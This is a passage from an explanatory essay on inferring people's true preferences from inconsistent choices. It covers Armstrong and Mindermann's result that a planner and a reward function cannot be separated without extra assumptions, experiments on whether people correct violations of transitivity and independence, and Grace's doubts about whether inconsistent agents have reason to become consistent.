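
| Joe's planner | Joe's rewards |
|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 for the item at the front, 0 for the other |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for the item at the front, 0 for the other |
| Takes the item at the front, whatever the rewards | 0 for both |
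| Takes the highest reward, but gives in to cake at the front | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake |
| Takes the highest reward, but gives in to fruit at the front | 1 for cake, 0 for fruit |

In the first row, Joe is a perfect planner with the reward function *R*, which is the Texas Sharpshooter function again. In the second, he is perfectly perverse and has the reward function −*R*, so he always gets what he likes least. In the third, he has no wants. The last two rows are the kind of reading purifiers look for, but they differ on which food he really wants.

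For ordinary scientific theories, such a tie would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, points out that if two theories make all the same predictions, we can use either one. But anyone who wants to help Joe has to know which reward function is his, because acting on the second row means giving him the opposite of what he would get under the first. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function the observer can't rule out under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

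Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. If a planner and reward function fit Joe, running the planner on the rewards produces a full description of his behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than that description alone. The pairs in the first three rows add very little to it, so they are among the simplest that fit. For the third row, for example, the program needs only a description of the behaviour and an instruction to produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

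Simplicity also fails to distinguish any sensible reading from its opposite. Given a planner and a reward function that fit Joe, we can put a minus sign in front of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it chooses. The behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the shortest program of all could stand for whichever pair we liked.)

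Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible reading of a human being is more complex than the three odd ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. They argue for this but don't prove it. In a published review of an earlier version of their paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer first called such an assumption strong and unjustified, but later found the explanation of it convincing. The case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on this point, because a sensible reading and its opposite are about equally simple.

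### Where the extra assumptions come from

Knowing how a person reaches a decision might help us infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and choosing whether to call or fold. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

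But we could draw that conclusion only if we already knew which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. We would also have to assume that she was trying to get what she wanted. Brain research can therefore narrow the plausible readings, but we still need assumptions. In Joe's case, it might show that he pays more attention to whatever is at the front, but that is true in both of the last two rows of the table.

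People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with sufficient data, would be enough to infer the rest.

We can rule out the strangest readings with the mild assumption that wanting something involves at least a tendency to take it when it is freely available. Joe then can't be perfectly perverse, and he can't be without wants if he has any preferences at all. This tendency seems to be part of what we mean by "want", so we don't need to learn it by watching Joe. But the readings in the last two rows both meet this condition. To choose between them, we need a more specific assumption, such as that sugar tempts people into mistakes more than fruit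 does, or that regret is a sign of error. Hausman makes these assumptions, and Infante and colleagues question them.

Upbringing and natural selection may explain why people share many of these assumptions, but that doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. People also disagree about some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to the Allais choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Leaving the decision to the person whose preferences we want to purify may not settle the matter, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

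The doctor still has to decide for the unconscious patient, and Infante and colleagues suggest that she could use Bleichrodt's method without claiming to have discovered what the patient really prefers. They compare this to a model of unemployment that assumes every worker has one home. Some real workers have two addresses and others have none, so the economist has to assign each of them a location, more or less arbitrarily, before running the model. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method similarly. They concede that whether true underlying preferences exist is controversial, and offer their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide quickly from poor data.

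## Whether people would become consistent on reflection

Anyone who purifies Joe's preferences from outside has to guess which of his choices were errors. Another approach is to show Joe the conflict and let him settle it. If people remove their inconsistencies once they notice them, a person's utility function might be the one they would reach by thinking for long enough. This reflective claim could be true even of someone whose present choices fit no utility function.

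Savage seems to have become consistent on reflection. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais put his pairs of gambles to Savage over lunch, and Savage's answers violated independence. Savage later pictured the gambles as lottery tickets and then switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which removed the conflict. He granted that in one sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but thought that in a subtler sense they could be.

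To satisfy independence, Savage had to change one of his answers, but changing either one would have worked. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $2,500,000 has a utility of 1, his final choices mean that $500,000 has a utility above 10/11, or about 0.91. If he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from the certain $500,000 (Gamble 1) to Gamble 2, the utility of $500,000 would have been below 10/11. A bolder person could look at the same tickets and make that change instead. It is also hard to tell whether Savage discovered a preference he already had or formed it while looking at the tickets.

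### Showing people their own violations

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices designed to make them violate the conditions of decision theory. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But the paper also notes that the early experiments were small, offered little or no real money, and often had the experimenter guide the discussion. An executive might well defer to a professor who has just explained why his answers conflict.

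Slovic and Tversky tried a more even-handed test in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices with imaginary money. Those who had violated independence read an argument for it, and those who had satisfied it read an argument for Allais's answers. Everyone then chose again, and few people changed their minds.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that later experiments with real money support this result. In one of them, 60 of 147 people violated independence before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, with 32 people having stopped violating it and 33 having started. Before the arguments, people violated independence in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 gave Allais's answers, so thinking about the arguments had made violations more systematic but no less common.

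Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the conditions. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get A instead of C. Any answer could affect what they were paid. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as giving this person C instead of A. About 85 per cent of people accepted each ordinary rule, and about 10 per cent accepted each opposite.

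The participants then chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite.

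| Rule the person had accepted | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six ordinary rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule.)

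When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an ordinary rule, they kept the rule about four times in five. This is good evidence that many of the violations were mistakes by the person's own standards. The evidence for independence is much weaker. Online, people were exactly as likely to bring their choices into line with the opposite of independence as with independence itself, though nobody has a good reason to follow the opposite.

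The online participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. People with above-average scores dropped the independence rule in 30 per cent of conflicts and changed their choices in 27 per cent. People with below-average scores dropped the rule in 17 per cent and changed their choices in 36 per cent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if careful thought led people to independence.

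Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data, accounting for repeated observations from the same people. They compared how often people corrected their choices to fit each rule with how often they corrected them to fit its opposite. Only transitivity and the contraction condition, which concerns choices from longer and shorter menus, did reliably better than their opposites. Some of the other comparisons involved very few people, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

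They then tested the contraction condition on 451 new people. Those who had accepted the condition and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms that some people want to follow the condition, but most violations remained. Just over half the participants had also accepted the opposite rule, which suggests many weren't reading closely.

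Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the condition, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. The difference matters for the claim that people would become consistent on reflection, because someone who doesn't understand a conflict hasn't yet reflected on it. Bayle and colleagues also suspect that violations of transitivity were easy to correct partly because some questions included one gamble that was clearly better than the others. A person whose choices formed a cycle on those questions had probably just been careless.

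Herweg and colleagues chose gambles for which people might have a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. They tested 237 people in Bonn and left out the opposite rules, which they thought had made the ordinary ones look more attractive. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices relating to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person in the end accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional, and the figure for transitivity was 73 per cent.

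Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43 per cent. "Intentional" may also be too strong, since it covers someone who turned down a rule, broke it, and changed nothing out of boredom. Tiredness seems to matter. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people paid $1 to choose without a rule, they left 33 per cent of the first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of the last.

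### One cycle and three repairs

Even people who want to be consistent may have several ways of doing it. Herweg and colleagues give an example of a cycle of preferences that someone might have because of regret, using gambles that depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–70 | Tickets 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middle | €14 | €14 | €3 |
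| Safe | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose Vera hates missing out on a much larger prize. She prefers the middle gamble to the bold one, because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She prefers the safe option to the middle gamble, because she would hate to get €3 when she could have had €9. But she prefers the bold gamble to the safe option, because she would hate to get €9 when she could have had €24. In a 1991 experiment with the same gambles at different stakes, 21 per cent of people made these circular choices.

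Vera now decides that her preferences should be transitive. As with Maurice's holidays, she can reverse any one of the three. Each repair also fits a different utility function for money, such as these:

| Preference Vera gives up | New order, best first | €3 | €5 | €9 | €14 | €24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold over safe | Safe, middle, bold | 0 | 40 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Safe over middle | Middle, bold, safe | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
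| Middle over bold | Bold, safe, middle | 0 | 25 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

On the top row, the bold gamble is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, the middle gamble 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 0 = 66.5, and the safe option 80. All three functions are ordinary, in that more money is always better and each extra euro is worth less than the one before. But they rank new options differently. Suppose someone offers Vera a choice between €5 and a gamble that pays €24 with a 30 per cent chance and €3 otherwise. The €5 has the higher expected utility under the top function, and the gamble has the higher expected utility under the other two.

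The utility function she ends up with may depend on the order in which she considers her preferences. Suppose she goes through the three preferences one at a time and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those she has already confirmed. She will keep the first two she considers and give up the third. A different order could therefore leave her with a different function, even if she were equally sincere and careful each time.

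The way someone presents the problem could have a similar effect. A table of tickets draws attention to regret, while a list of each gamble's prizes and chances may make Vera think more about the size of the prizes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, there was more than one way to make inconsistent choices consistent. Participants who wanted their choices to follow independence therefore had to select one of the consistent pairs.

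Vera might have a good reason to prefer one repair if she holds some preferences more firmly than others. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices they switched back to fit the rule were the ones they had found hardest to make. If Vera would pay a euro to keep each of two preferences but only a cent to keep the third, it makes sense to give up the third. However, the amount she would pay may depend on which regret she has just been thinking about.

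Or she may keep all three preferences because she thinks regret is worth avoiding. She could then treat "€5 after passing up €14" as a different outcome from "€5". After reflecting, she might have a utility function over outcomes described in this much detail, or no utility function.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies on people's further thought converging, so the possibility of several endpoints is a problem for it. If Vera's further thought could lead to any of the three functions, an AI that followed the proposal might act only on what they have in common. All three favour more money over less, but there is no pair of her gambles that all three rank the same way. The AI would then have a partial ranking, much like the one Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives for Joe, instead of a utility function.

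### Whether an inconsistent person has reason to change

The experiments let people correct their choices, and the usual argument for correcting them is that inconsistency costs money. But Grace doubts that inconsistent creatures must have reason, by their own values, to become consistent. A person's own valuations may favour becoming less consistent just as much as becoming more consistent.

Suppose Ben is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He buys an apple for $2 and then sells it for $1. Both trades are fair by his own valuations, but together they lose him a dollar, which seems like a reason to change his preferences. Similarly, the dean's job candidate lost $3 through three exchanges that each seemed an improvement. Grace asks why the loss should count for more than the improvements.

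This inconsistency can spread to Ben's other values. If an apple is worth both $1 and $2 to him, then $1 is worth the same as $2, and a $2 loaf of bread is worth either one apple or two. By linking enough of these comparisons, we can make almost anything Ben might trade worth the same as anything else, much as one contradiction in logic lets us prove any statement. Ben could then assign any value to becoming consistent, and the same value to becoming less consistent.

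This step assumes that Ben's indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, but it need not, since he already violates conditions of this sort. If we ask him directly, he will say he prefers $2 to $1. Grace recognises that slightly inconsistent people don't regard everything as equally good, and that people seem to become more consistent over time, though it is puzzling why they should.

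One reader answered that people can't keep a whole situation in mind, so they notice different wants when they make different comparisons. Someone might prefer five lovely plates with ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because more plates are useful. They might prefer five decent plates to that mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and prefer the five lovely plates to the five decent ones. If a trader led them round this cycle for a fee, they would soon notice that they had the same plates as at the start and less money. Going round again would lose them more money and satisfy none of their other desires, unless they enjoy swapping plates.

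This is a good reason to stop trading but a weaker reason to become consistent. The collector can refuse the next swap and keep all three preferences, and Ben can avoid the loss without deciding what an apple is worth.

Other readers tried to limit the problem. One suggested that it might not extend to things people refuse to trade for ordinary goods, such as friendships. Another pointed out that natural selection tends to eliminate creatures that waste energy going in circles. That could explain why people are fairly consistent, but it doesn't give Ben a reason to change. A third was happiest when not having to behave like an agent at all, and thought consistency took a lot of effort. Someone like that might be better off losing a few dollars than working out what everything is worth.

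Grace expects that inconsistent creatures often want to reform, and that they usually end up with preferences close to their original ones. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more probably settle on twelve than develop an unrelated passion. But Grace is unsure that there is a right way for a creature to correct its own preferences.
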